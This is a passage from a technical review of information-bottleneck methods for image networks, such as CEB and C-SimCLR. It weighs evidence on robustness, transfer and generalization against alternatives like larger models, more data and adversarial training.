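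for every pair of images x and x′. With κ = 1,024, two codes whose centres are 10 degrees apart have a KL divergence of about 13.7 nats. If the images are an L2 distance of 10 apart, L must be at least 0.37. If training brings the centres to within 5 degrees, the divergence falls to 3.4 nats and the bound to 0.19. C-SimCLR's penalty reduces nearly the same divergence for each pair of views, so it lowers this bound on the training pairs.

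This bound is a lower limit on L, and guaranteeing smoothness would require an upper limit. The true value of L depends on the pair of images, among all possible images, where the function is least smooth, but training covers only pairs of views from the training set. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that C-SimCLR could still learn a highly non-smooth function and do not claim to have proved global smoothness, though they would find it surprising if C-SimCLR were less smooth than SimCLR.

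As with the supervised bottlenecks, the pairs left out include a photograph and its attacked copy. The paper includes no adversarial attacks.

As the researchers point out, the argument also doesn't apply to C-BYOL, because C-BYOL uses different encoders for the two codes it compares. Yet C-BYOL had the larger gains on clean images and on most of the shift benchmarks, so smoothness of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

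To check the argument, they estimated local smoothness on 10,000 training and 50,000 validation photographs by raising or lowering brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. C-SimCLR's average estimate was lower, meaning smoother, for all eight changes. For six of them, its average on validation photographs was no higher than SimCLR's on training photographs. This is good evidence of smoothness under colour changes, but both networks had already been trained on such changes. The test doesn't show that the codes are smoother under a new viewpoint or style.

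### Newer tests

Independent reruns of C-SimCLR and C-BYOL are hard to find. The closest newer test comes from Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, who limit the information that passes through the projection head without adding noise. Let Z₁ be the layer before the head, Z₂ the head's output, R the self-supervised training target and Y the label of a later task. They prove that

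I(Y;Z₁) ≥ I(Z₁;R) − I(Z₁;Z₂) + I(R;Y)

The left side of the inequality is the information the deployed layer contains about the later task. The inequality guarantees a minimum for this information, which rises when the head passes on less of Z₁, as long as the head keeps what is needed for the training target. This would explain how compressing a discarded code could help the layer before it. But a higher minimum doesn't necessarily mean the layer contains more information about the task.

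Ouyang and colleagues tried three ways of limiting the head on an 18-layer ResNet: a penalty on an estimate of I(Z₁;Z₂), rounding each output to a few levels, and keeping only the most active units of a hidden layer. They tested each with SimCLR and with Barlow Twins, another self-supervised method. Linear evaluation accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons, by 0.26 to 3.99 points. For SimCLR on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.4% with the penalty, 60.2% with rounding and 62.0% with sparsity. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 categories, the gains were 1.0 to 1.9 points. As in C-SimCLR, accuracy rose and then fell as the limits became stricter.

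These results make it more plausible that restricting the head helps by itself, because there was no added noise that could also explain the gains. But the benefit may not come from limiting the number of bits. The rounded SimCLR head allowed 30 levels per dimension, so four dimensions alone had 810,000 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images its own code. The main experiments also have no reported variation between runs and include no natural shifts, so they support the claim about later tasks but add nothing to the 2021 evidence on robustness.

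Self-supervised learning has since moved to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes recent self-supervised transformers as more robust to some natural shifts than earlier leading methods, without any additional intervention. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) still trains by maximizing the information that views share, but notes that later tasks may need more than this shared information. Comparing either kind of model trained with CEB's noise and penalty against one trained with the noise alone would show whether the 2021 gains hold on stronger networks.

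## When discarding information harms transfer and generalization

The case for information-constrained representations depends on the assumption that a network can safely discard whatever its training task does not need. This assumption can fail when a feature that predicts the label during training later stops doing so, or when a later task depends on a feature that the training labels did not require. Most experiments on this question used ordinary deterministic networks, so they test the assumption more directly than they test VIB or CEB.

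### Colour and shape

Suppose every image shows one of two shapes in one of two colours, and there are two equally common labels. In the training data, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and shape 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. A feature that agrees with the label with probability p provides this many bits about it:

1 + p·log2 p + (1−p)·log2(1−p)

Suppose an image has two binary features, colour and shape, and a balanced binary label that agrees with colour in 90% of training examples and with shape in 75%. Colour then carries 0.53 bits of information about the label and shape carries 0.19, so a code that has room for one feature and is trained to predict the label keeps colour. If colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test, a classifier using this code is 10% accurate, whereas one using shape would still be 75% accurate if shape's agreement with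 the label had not changed.

This can happen even without a hard limit of one feature. Given the colour, shape adds only 0.07 bits about the label but takes another 0.88 bits to store. If a code must keep or drop each feature whole, keeping only colour optimizes the bottleneck objective at any β between about 0.08 and 0.53. The loss of shape can't be detected from accuracy on the training distribution, because shape never changes the best guess, since colour is right three times out of four when the two features disagree.

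For the same reason, an uncompressed network that made the best use of both features would also follow the colour and score 10%. Its advantage is that retraining can repair it. If colour became random at test, retraining the classifier on the full code with some new labelled examples could bring accuracy to 75%, while no classifier could beat 50% using a code that contains only colour.

The second problem can occur even when the images don't change. Suppose the training label is the shape, colour is independent of shape, and the later task is to name the colour. A one-bit code for shape solves the training task perfectly. Storing colour would take another bit without improving the prediction, so the optimal code omits it at any β above zero. In CEB, colour is entirely residual information. A classifier trained on this code then names the colour correctly 50% of the time, however many labelled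 examples it gets.

### What several training environments add

It is impossible to tell from a single training set that colour is unreliable. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) studies data from several environments, such as photographs taken in different places. Features that relate to the label in the same way in every environment are called invariant, and the rest are called spurious.

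Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn a representation for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. The right confidence in a prediction based on colour then differs between environments, so using colour violates IRM's requirement.

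Whether a bottleneck helps depends on how much the invariant features reveal about the label. Suppose shape determines the label completely, and the background agrees with it 90% of the time. A classifier can give the background some weight and still make no training errors in any environment, so IRM does not rule this out. But among codes that allow perfect accuracy, the bottleneck selects shape alone, which has an entropy of 1 bit, over shape and background together, which have 1.47 bits.

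The bottleneck keeps the wrong feature when the invariant features only partly determine the label and a spurious feature predicts it better. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, the label is a noisy function of two invariant bits, and a single spurious bit matches the label more often than that function does. Compression favours the spurious bit because it takes less information to store and predicts the label better. The original colour-and-shape example has the same problem.

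For linear models, they prove when each method guarantees the lowest possible worst-case error across environments:

| Setting | Ordinary training | IRM | Bottleneck | Bottleneck and IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, invariant features fully informative | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification, invariant features partly informative | No | No | No | Yes |
| Regression, invariant features partly informative | No | Yes | No | Yes |
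| Classification, invariant features may leave their training range | No | No | No | No |

In the first two rows, the invariant features stay within the range seen in training, but the spurious ones may leave it. In the fully informative case, ordinary training is enough if all features and their combinations stay within range. The guarantee in the first row also requires that there be a gap between the classes and that the spurious features be a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. The regression guarantee requires more than twice as many training environments as input dimensions, which would be more than 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values.

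The last row is an impossibility result. If there is a gap between the classes, more than one dividing line fits the training data perfectly. Test points may fall where two such lines classify them differently, and no algorithm can determine from the training data which line is right.

Ahuja and colleagues penalized the variance of the representation in their experiments, rather than a measured number of bits. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

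| Test | Ordinary training | IRM | Bottleneck | Bottleneck and IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, two classes with noisy labels | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Animals photographed at a new camera location | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| Objects on new background colours | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |

The experiment in the second row has nearly the same design as the colour-and-shape example. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, while its colour agrees 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% at test. The bottleneck's 50.2% accuracy is what guessing would achieve, so the penalty probably helped only by making the network ignore the image. The researchers also chose the penalty weights for this row using labelled data from the test environment. When they used only training environments, all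 four methods scored between 16% and 19%.

The ten-class result is better evidence for the bottleneck, because its gain of 11.5 points did not depend on tuning with test data. But a network trained on digits with uninformative colours reached 99.0%, so the bottleneck closed only about 30% of the gap. This contradicts the paper's statement that the bottleneck always came close to that network's accuracy when invariant features were fully informative. The 6.6-point gain on animal photographs over three runs is less certain, since ordinary training alone had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

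Combining the penalties was also less reliable than the theory suggests. On a synthetic cow-versus-camel classification task with six environments, the error rate was 2% with the bottleneck alone and 43% with the combined penalties.

Sometimes no invariant representation exists. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, give the example of predicting pneumonia diagnoses from X-rays when hospitals use different diagnostic criteria. The hospital then affects the label directly, and in general no representation computed from the X-ray can remove that dependence. Slavutsky and Blei instead model the hospital's effect and average over it, and they report better results than invariance methods. Their goal is good average accuracy in new environments, which is easier to achieve than a worst-case guarantee.

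Methods that compress their inputs can still generalize to new environments. *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a noisy one-dimensional code and reports better prediction in new environments, including for sepsis in intensive care. The method also estimates which training environments a new input resembles, so the improvement may not come from the narrow code.

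### What two views do not share

In self-supervised learning, the second view of a photograph takes the place of the label. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, ask what happens to information that the two views do not share. (Haoqing Wang, the first author, is not the Wang of the HSIC bottleneck.) Let v₁ and v₂ be the views, and let T be the target of a later task. If Z is a minimal sufficient code of v₁, meaning that it contains only what the views share, then

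I(v₁;T) = I(Z;T) + I(v₁;T|v₂)

The last term is the information about the later task that the first view contains but the code has lost. Suppose random colour changes leave v₂ with no information about the colour in v₁. If the later task is to name that colour, and the two possible colours are equally common, the code loses the entire bit of information the task requires. Wang and colleagues give the example of a video and its soundtrack, which share enough information to identify a person but not enough to track an object.

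They then tried to make codes keep more of the input, in one method by adding a loss term for reconstructing the image from its code. They also tested the opposite, a penalty on information that the views do not share. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The last row averages all six transfer datasets, including two not shown.

| Linear evaluation on | SimCLR | With noise in the code | With noise and a penalty on unshared information | With reconstruction |
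|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Textures | 29.5 | 31.7 | 31.2 | 33.7 |
| Bird species | 8.9 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Flowers | 42.8 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 54.2 |
| Traffic signs | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Average of six transfer datasets | 59.8 | 60.5 | 60.4 | 63.8 |

Reconstruction raised average transfer accuracy by 4.0 points but did not change accuracy on CIFAR-10, the original task. The penalty on unshared information made little difference beyond the noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that SimCLR's code was already close to minimal. But the penalty may not have removed much information, because, as in C-SimCLR, it mostly strengthens the pull between views already present in SimCLR's loss.

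Another possible explanation for the reconstruction result is that, because the encoder was deterministic, reconstruction mainly made information already in the code easier for a linear classifier to use. Reconstruction also gave the network a second training task. Accuracy fell when the weight on the added term was too high.

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, adding reconstruction raised accuracy over the SimCLR baseline by 0.6 points on ImageNet, 3.7 on CIFAR-100 and about 1 on each of the other transfer datasets. Average precision for object detection rose from 45.5 to 48.1 on one dataset and from 38.6 to 39.3 on another. Detection requires locating objects, and random crops remove some of the location information from the code. The baseline was well below SimCLR's best published accuracy because limited resources kept the batches too small and the training too short.

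As SimCLR training went from 100 to 600 epochs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose but average transfer accuracy fell. Training with labels did not prevent poor transfer. When a supervised CIFAR-10 network was trained with an added term that spreads representations apart, its accuracy on flower classification rose from 46.1% to 53.2%, while its CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed within 0.1 points.

These results are compatible with the gains that C-SimCLR and C-BYOL made on downstream tasks, because the penalty in those networks applied to a code that was discarded after training.

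### Better class separation, worse transfer

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine loss functions and regularizers for supervised ImageNet training, with eight ResNet-50s for each. They froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on eight other datasets. For every network they also measured class separation:

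R² = 1 − (average distance within classes / average distance overall)

The distance between two codes in the penultimate layer is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. R² is 0.5 if codes of the same class are on average half as far apart as codes in general, and 1 if all images of each class have the same code. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the nine.

| Training loss | ImageNet | R² | Car models | Bird species | Pet breeds |
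|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 55.4 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 53.6 | 92.9 |
| Dropout on the penultimate layer | 77.5 | 0.46 | 54.7 | 53.6 | 92.6 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 45.4 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 21.8 | 84.7 |

Every alternative loss separated the classes more than ordinary cross-entropy did. Losses that separated the classes more tended to have lower average transfer accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.93 across the nine losses.

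The losses differ in other ways too, so the researchers varied only the temperature of one loss, cosine softmax. As the temperature rose from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, but R² rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Someone who chose the temperature by ImageNet accuracy could therefore lose 19 points on cars without noticing.

Pet breeds are the exception, because 25 of the 37 breeds in that dataset are also ImageNet classes. Networks with higher class separation also did better when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the ImageNet classifier on only 40,000 images. They describe codes with high separation as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. Pulling all car images together helps a network recognize cars but removes the differences between car models.

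None of the nine losses penalizes mutual information, but CEB's penalty also pulls codes towards their class means. Stronger CEB compression should therefore increase class separation and hurt transfer, although Fischer and Alemi did not report transfer results. Dropout lowered accuracy on car models by 5.6 points, which suggests that adding noise can also hurt transfer even when there is no penalty.

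The damage was mostly confined to the last layers. Networks trained with different losses had similar codes in their first two thirds, and fine-tuning the whole network on the new task nearly removed the gap. Accuracy on car models was then 91.3% for both ordinary cross-entropy and cosine softmax, and 91.4% for squared error. Losing transferable detail in the final code therefore matters most when users freeze the network. These results are evidence about new tasks rather than robustness, because the choice of loss affected accuracy under distribution shift much less than it affected linear transfer.

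### The tunnel effect

Deep networks can lose useful detail even when nobody adds a bottleneck or changes the loss. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer in several kinds of image network. Accuracy on the original task rose through the early layers and then levelled off. The researchers call the later layers, starting where accuracy reaches 95% of its final value, the "tunnel".

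In a 19-layer VGG network, the tunnel began at layer 7 for CIFAR-10 and layer 8 for CIFAR-100. In a 34-layer residual network, it began at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100. Inside the VGG tunnel, codes of the same class moved closer together and the class centres moved farther apart. The codes came to vary noticeably in only about as many directions as there were classes.

To test transfer, Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained linear classifiers on ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then declined over the tunnel's layers along with the number of directions. They call this out-of-distribution performance, but the classifiers learned new classes from labelled examples, so this report treats it as transfer rather than robustness to natural shift.

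To test forgetting, the researchers split CIFAR-10 into two five-class tasks and trained a VGG network on one and then the other. Accuracy on the first task fell from 92.0% to about 51%. Retraining only the final classifier on first-task data raised it to 56.1%, but a classifier attached just before the tunnel reached 74.4%. The tunnel had therefore made some information about the first task unusable, at least for a linear classifier, which lowered accuracy by 18 points.

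This compression reduced the detail a linear classifier could use. It is not a measured reduction in mutual information, because the networks were deterministic. Taking features from an earlier layer avoids much of the problem, as it did with the losses that Kornblith and colleagues compared.

Tunnel length depends on the network and the training data. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but not the useful part. In the residual network, the tunnel was 14 layers long after training on CIFAR-10 but 5 after training on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The number of classes mattered less within a single dataset. Training on 30% of the CIFAR-100 classes instead of all of them moved the start of the tunnel by one layer in both networks.

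Image size also affects the length of the tunnel. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) trains the same 17-layer VGG-style network on one dataset at two resolutions. The tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 with images 32 pixels wide, but only layers 13 to 16 with images 224 pixels wide. The paper also criticizes the 2023 experiments for using only small images, leaving out vision transformers, and not controlling for data augmentation, which can itself improve generalization. The long tunnels found in those experiments may therefore overstate the effect in networks trained on larger images.

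### Setting the penalty by a broader target

These failures may come from narrow training targets rather than from compression. If the labels name both shape and colour, a code that keeps both gains a bit of label information for each bit it stores, so keeping colour improves the objective at any β below 1. The penalty would then remove only information that a wide range of tasks does not need. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that larger datasets with richer labels could ease the conflict between training accuracy and transfer, and the shorter tunnel after training on CIFAR-100 is consistent with this idea. Neither study tested it with an information penalty.

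It is unclear what makes a training target broad enough to preserve the information that later tasks need. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, yet networks trained on it still lost much of their ability to distinguish car models. A self-supervised target has no classes, but it depends on which random changes the designers apply to the images, and those changes also determine what information the representation loses.

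A broader target may also weaken the original argument for robustness. The more detail the target requires, the less the penalty can remove, and an attacker may exploit some of the detail that remains. A broader target doesn't fix unreliable features either. In the first example, a code that contains both colour and shape still gives 10% accuracy if its classifier learned to rely on colour.

The strength of the penalty, β, is also hard to choose. Researchers usually choose it based on accuracy on the pretraining task, but the temperature experiment shows that this accuracy can stay flat while transfer gets much worse. Choosing β based on accuracy on downstream tasks would avoid this, but only for tasks known in advance.

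## Larger deterministic models and more data

Developers who want a more robust network can also keep it deterministic and make it wider or deeper, or train it on more images. Fischer and Alemi provide the most direct comparison between these options and an information constraint, because they trained ordinary and CEB networks of several sizes on the same ImageNet images.

### CEB against width and depth

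The usual summary score for ImageNet-C, mean corruption error, compares a network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It divides the network's total error over the five strengths of each corruption by AlexNet's, then averages the ratios over the 15 corruptions. A score of 64.4 means the network makes about 64% as many errors as AlexNet. The table gives this score along with error rates in percent, so lower is better in every column. All the networks were trained with AutoAugment.

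| Network | Clean error | ImageNet-C score | ImageNet-A error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 22.5 | 64.4 | 94.2 |
| With CEB | 21.9 | 62.1 | 92.0 |
| With double width | 21.8 | 62.0 | 89.8 |
| With 152 layers | 20.7 | 57.4 | 87.1 |
| With double width and CEB | 20.2 | 57.8 | 88.1 |
| With 152 layers and CEB | 19.9 | 55.0 | 86.5 |
| With 152 layers and double width | 20.7 | 57.8 | 84.6 |
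| With 152 layers, double width and CEB | 19.3 | 53.2 | 82.0 |
| The same, with the consistent classifier | 19.1 | 52.6 | 81.8 |

On ImageNet-C, CEB improved the ResNet-50 by 2.3 points and doubling the network's width improved it by 2.4, a difference far too small to matter when each result comes from a single training run. Increasing the depth from 50 to 152 layers improved it by 7.0 points, about three times as much. CEB compares less well on the unedited photographs of ImageNet-A, where it lowered the error by 2.2 points, compared with 4.4 for doubling the width and 7.1 for increasing the depth.

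CEB's advantage is that it adds no computation per image. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of multiplications per image, and tripling the number of layers roughly triples it. CEB therefore matched the wider network's ImageNet-C score with about a quarter of the computation.

The ranking also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Without AutoAugment, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 77.0 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. CEB lowered this to 72.0 and extra layers lowered it to 71.9, so the two helped about equally. AutoAugment, which alters the training images, lowered the ordinary network's score to 64.4 on its own, making it the most effective of the four interventions on this benchmark.

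Increasing the size of the undefended networks barely improved their robustness to the ten-step attacks described earlier. CEB did better, but the 2021 re-test showed that attacks this weak can miss many errors.

### Whether CEB helps larger networks more

Fischer and Alemi state that CEB improves clean accuracy more in larger networks, and they expect still larger gains in networks bigger than theirs. They cite gains of 1.2 points for the ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 without AutoAugment, and of 1.6 and 1.8 points for the double-width networks with AutoAugment and the consistent classifier.

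One of these figures doesn't match their table, where the ResNet-152 without AutoAugment improved from 22.4% to 21.6% error, a gain of 0.8 points rather than 1.2. The comparison also changes the width, the augmentation and the classifier at once. The shallower of the two wide networks had the largest gain, 1.8 points.

Comparisons between networks that differ only in size support the claim for width but not for depth. With standard CEB and AutoAugment, doubling the width raised the gain on clean images from 0.6 to 1.6 points at 50 layers and from 0.8 to 1.4 at 152 layers. The gain on ImageNet-C nearly doubled in both cases. Adding layers had no consistent effect on the gain on clean images, which fell by 0.4 points without AutoAugment, rose by 0.2 with it at standard width, and fell by 0.2 with it at double width. Each comparison relies on four networks, each trained once.

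The larger gain at double width may be due as much to overfitting in the ordinary network as to CEB. Widening the ordinary ResNet-152 left its clean error at 20.7% and slightly worsened its ImageNet-C score, which Fischer and Alemi interpret as a sign of overfitting. Almost any regularizer helps a network that overfits. Kornblith and colleagues found that label smoothing and dropout each raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy about as much as CEB did here with AutoAugment. Without results for a wide network trained with one of those methods, it is unclear whether the extra gain requires an information penalty.

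### Scaling laws for adversarial training

For robustness to attack, the relevant alternative is to enlarge networks trained on attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps on CIFAR-10 under the usual L∞ limit of 8/255. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, they added up to 100 million made by image generators.

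They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss of a network from the resources used to train it:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

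B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The researchers compared the same network on better and worse images, which they produced by using different generators and by running one of them for more or fewer steps. Better images lowered the loss at a given amount of computation and made extra data more useful.

For good images, the fitted formula implies that ten times the computation is best used to train a network about 3.0 times as large on a dataset about 3.3 times as large. By this formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation on more images, reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the record holder. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computation to train a larger network, which reached 73.7%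 under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images.

The predicted returns from further scaling are poor. Even with perfect generated images, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which the researchers put at roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. Their best network took a little over 10^21. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong about the accuracy limit, but two different formulas gave similar values for the remaining loss (0.48 and 0.52).

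To find out what a ceiling below 100% might mean, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, and got about 64% right. Assuming they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. After also consulting GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer showed a recognizable example of the labelled class. In some, the attack had made the object look like a different animal or vehicle to people as well. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

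The match between the two 90% figures is less impressive than it looks. The three people did about 25 points better on the clean versions of the same images, which still leaves around 300 errors, or a third of the total, on images that were hard to recognize even before the attack. The human figure also comes from attacks on one network, and attacks on another might confuse people more or less often.

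However, the invalid images do matter for information constraints. If an attack has made a horse look like a deer, a code that keeps only what identifies the animal will encode a deer, and neither compression nor a larger network can correct that error.

### What leads the robustness leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts results from stronger attacks designed for a particular defence. It admits only deterministic networks, because random ones often just make gradient attacks harder. This rule would exclude a VIB network that samples its code at test time, but not a CEB network, which switches off its noise.

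The 73.7% network ranks first on their CIFAR-10 list for L∞ attacks. All 75 defended networks on that list keep at least 41% accuracy under attack. The best CEB network from the 2021 re-test kept 15.8% under a different set of strong attacks, which would place it below all of them.

Several entries differ mainly in size or data. With the method of *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), accuracy under attack is 58.5% for an 18-layer network, 63.4% for a wide 28-layer network and 66.1% for a still wider 70-layer network. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), extra training images raised a 70-layer network's accuracy under attack from 57.1% to 65.9% and its clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. These gains are far larger than the 0.3 points by which information bottleneck distillation beat a similar method on CIFAR-10,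 but they also required far more computation.

The list also casts doubt on MeanSparse, the edit that reportedly raised the 73.71% network to 75.28%. Croce and colleagues list the edited network at 73.10%, below the original, and another network at 71.07% before the edit and 68.94% after it. They give no reason for the lower figures, but an attack designed for MeanSparse would explain them. If so, the reported improvement came from misleading gradients that weakened AutoAttack, and MeanSparse is no longer good evidence that discarding detail helps an adversarially trained network.

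*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 networks from the leaderboard and still used the higher MeanSparse figure for CIFAR-10. The survey's highest ImageNet score, 62.1% under an L∞ limit of 4/255, also belongs to a MeanSparse network and may be too high for the same reason. The newest network in the survey is from 2024, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what more recent resources could achieve.

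Bunzel mainly studies how much accuracy networks lose on clean images when they are trained to be robust. Across 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than for ordinary networks of the same architecture. The average clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, though architectures and training methods also changed over that period.

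Robustness to attack doesn't guarantee robustness to other changes. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 74.4% accurate on images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks reach only 22% to 39%. Adversarial training does, however, help on average across all the corruptions.

### Training ordinary networks on more images

Most large vision models never train on attacked images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 of them in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. The models had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested each model on random colour changes, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the image, inserted objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

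The paper calls all six "attacks", but none searches for the most harmful change, so the study provides no evidence about adversarial robustness.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of originally correct answers that become wrong after the change. Averaged over the six categories, it fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models usually train on larger datasets, however, so each of these figures includes some of the other's effect. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both factors together:

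success rate = 137.67 − 0.46·log10(images) − 12.53·log10(parameters)

With model size held fixed, a tenfold increase in data lowers the predicted success rate by only half a point. Going from the smallest dataset in the study to the largest lowers it by 2 points, while doubling the number of parameters lowers it by 3.8 points.

The formula doesn't justify concluding that data hardly matters. It predicts a success rate of 20.4% for DINOv2-G, the most robust model, and 30.4% for Swinv2-L, but the measured rates were 10.3% and 16.8%. These errors are about as large as the effect of a tenfold change in parameters, so the formula leaves out something important. Many of the models with the most data were also tested differently. The CLIP models classified images using only the names of the ImageNet categories, while most of the others had been trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

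More controlled comparisons are kinder to data. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more images were almost always more robust.

DINOv2's results also suggest that the choice of images matters. The model was trained on 142 million selected images, and its largest version slightly outperformed two SigLIP models of similar size trained on about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models did worse than expected for the amount of data they were trained on, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of images and captions collected from the web. This is plausible, but DINOv2 and CLIP differ in their training objectives as well as their data. Bartoldson and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence about quality because they changed the images but kept the training method the same. However, it covers only adversarial training on one small dataset.

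A little well-chosen training can also replace a lot of scale, at least for a known problem. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for three more epochs with geometric patterns over half of the images. On a ten-category test with such patterns, it and a DINOv2 model more than three times its size came closest to the human participants. The ResNet-50 handled new arrangements of the shapes, but not new colours. Developers therefore cannot rely on this method unless they can predict the change.

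### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

The expected gains calculated earlier for C-SimCLR and C-BYOL were a rough way to estimate effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

The prediction comes from a curve fitted to many ordinary models. Suppose the curve predicts 63% accuracy on a new set of photographs for a model with 75% clean accuracy, and 67% for a model with 80%. If both models reach 67% on the new photographs, the effective robustness of the first is 4 points and that of the second is zero.

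Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced this measure in 2020 after testing about 200 ImageNet models. After accounting for clean accuracy, they found that most methods meant to increase robustness had little effect on natural shifts, and that robustness to synthetic damage often did not transfer to them. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues found a similarly close relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy for satellite photographs and wildlife cameras. The relation was weaker for some other data, such as certain CIFAR-10 corruptions and tissue images from different hospitals, so the fitted curve needs checking for each new shift.

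With AutoAugment, adding layers to the ordinary ResNet-50 improved its ImageNet-C score by 3.9 points for each point of clean accuracy gained, and CEB improved it by 3.8. On ImageNet-A, the figures are 3.9 and 3.7. CEB at this size therefore gained about as much under distribution shift as one would expect from any change that improved clean accuracy equally. An ImageNet-C gain several times larger than the clean gain does not by itself show extra robustness.

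Without AutoAugment, CEB gained 4.2 points on ImageNet-C per point of clean accuracy at 50 layers and 7.8 at 152 layers, compared with 3.2 from added depth. CEB may therefore supply some of the tolerance to synthetic corruption that augmentation otherwise provides. It had no such advantage on the natural photographs of ImageNet-A, where the ResNet-50 gained 1.6 points per clean point from CEB and 2.1 from depth. These ratios are rough because each is a gain divided by a small difference in clean accuracy between single runs.

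CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first widely known model with large effective robustness on several natural shifts at once. It is trained to match images from the web with their captions. It differed from earlier classifiers in the size of its dataset, the kinds of images in it, its use of language during training and at test time, and its loss function. Any of these differences could explain its robustness.

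Alex Fang and colleagues examined all five factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). In one experiment, they used CLIP's method to train models on a version of ImageNet that included the photographs' original captions but lacked the variety of CLIP's images. These models were not noticeably more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the same accuracy. The researchers concluded that CLIP's more diverse training images caused most of its gain in robustness, and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

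This result complicates the argument that networks fail under natural shift because they retain too much detail. CLIP improved by training on more kinds of images, with no explicit limit on the information in its code. More varied data may still lead a network to ignore unreliable details, because a background that appears with one label in ImageNet appears with many others on the web. In that case, the data has the effect intended for the constraint, but more selectively, because it shows which details are unreliable, while a penalty on the number of bits does not distinguish them from reliable ones.

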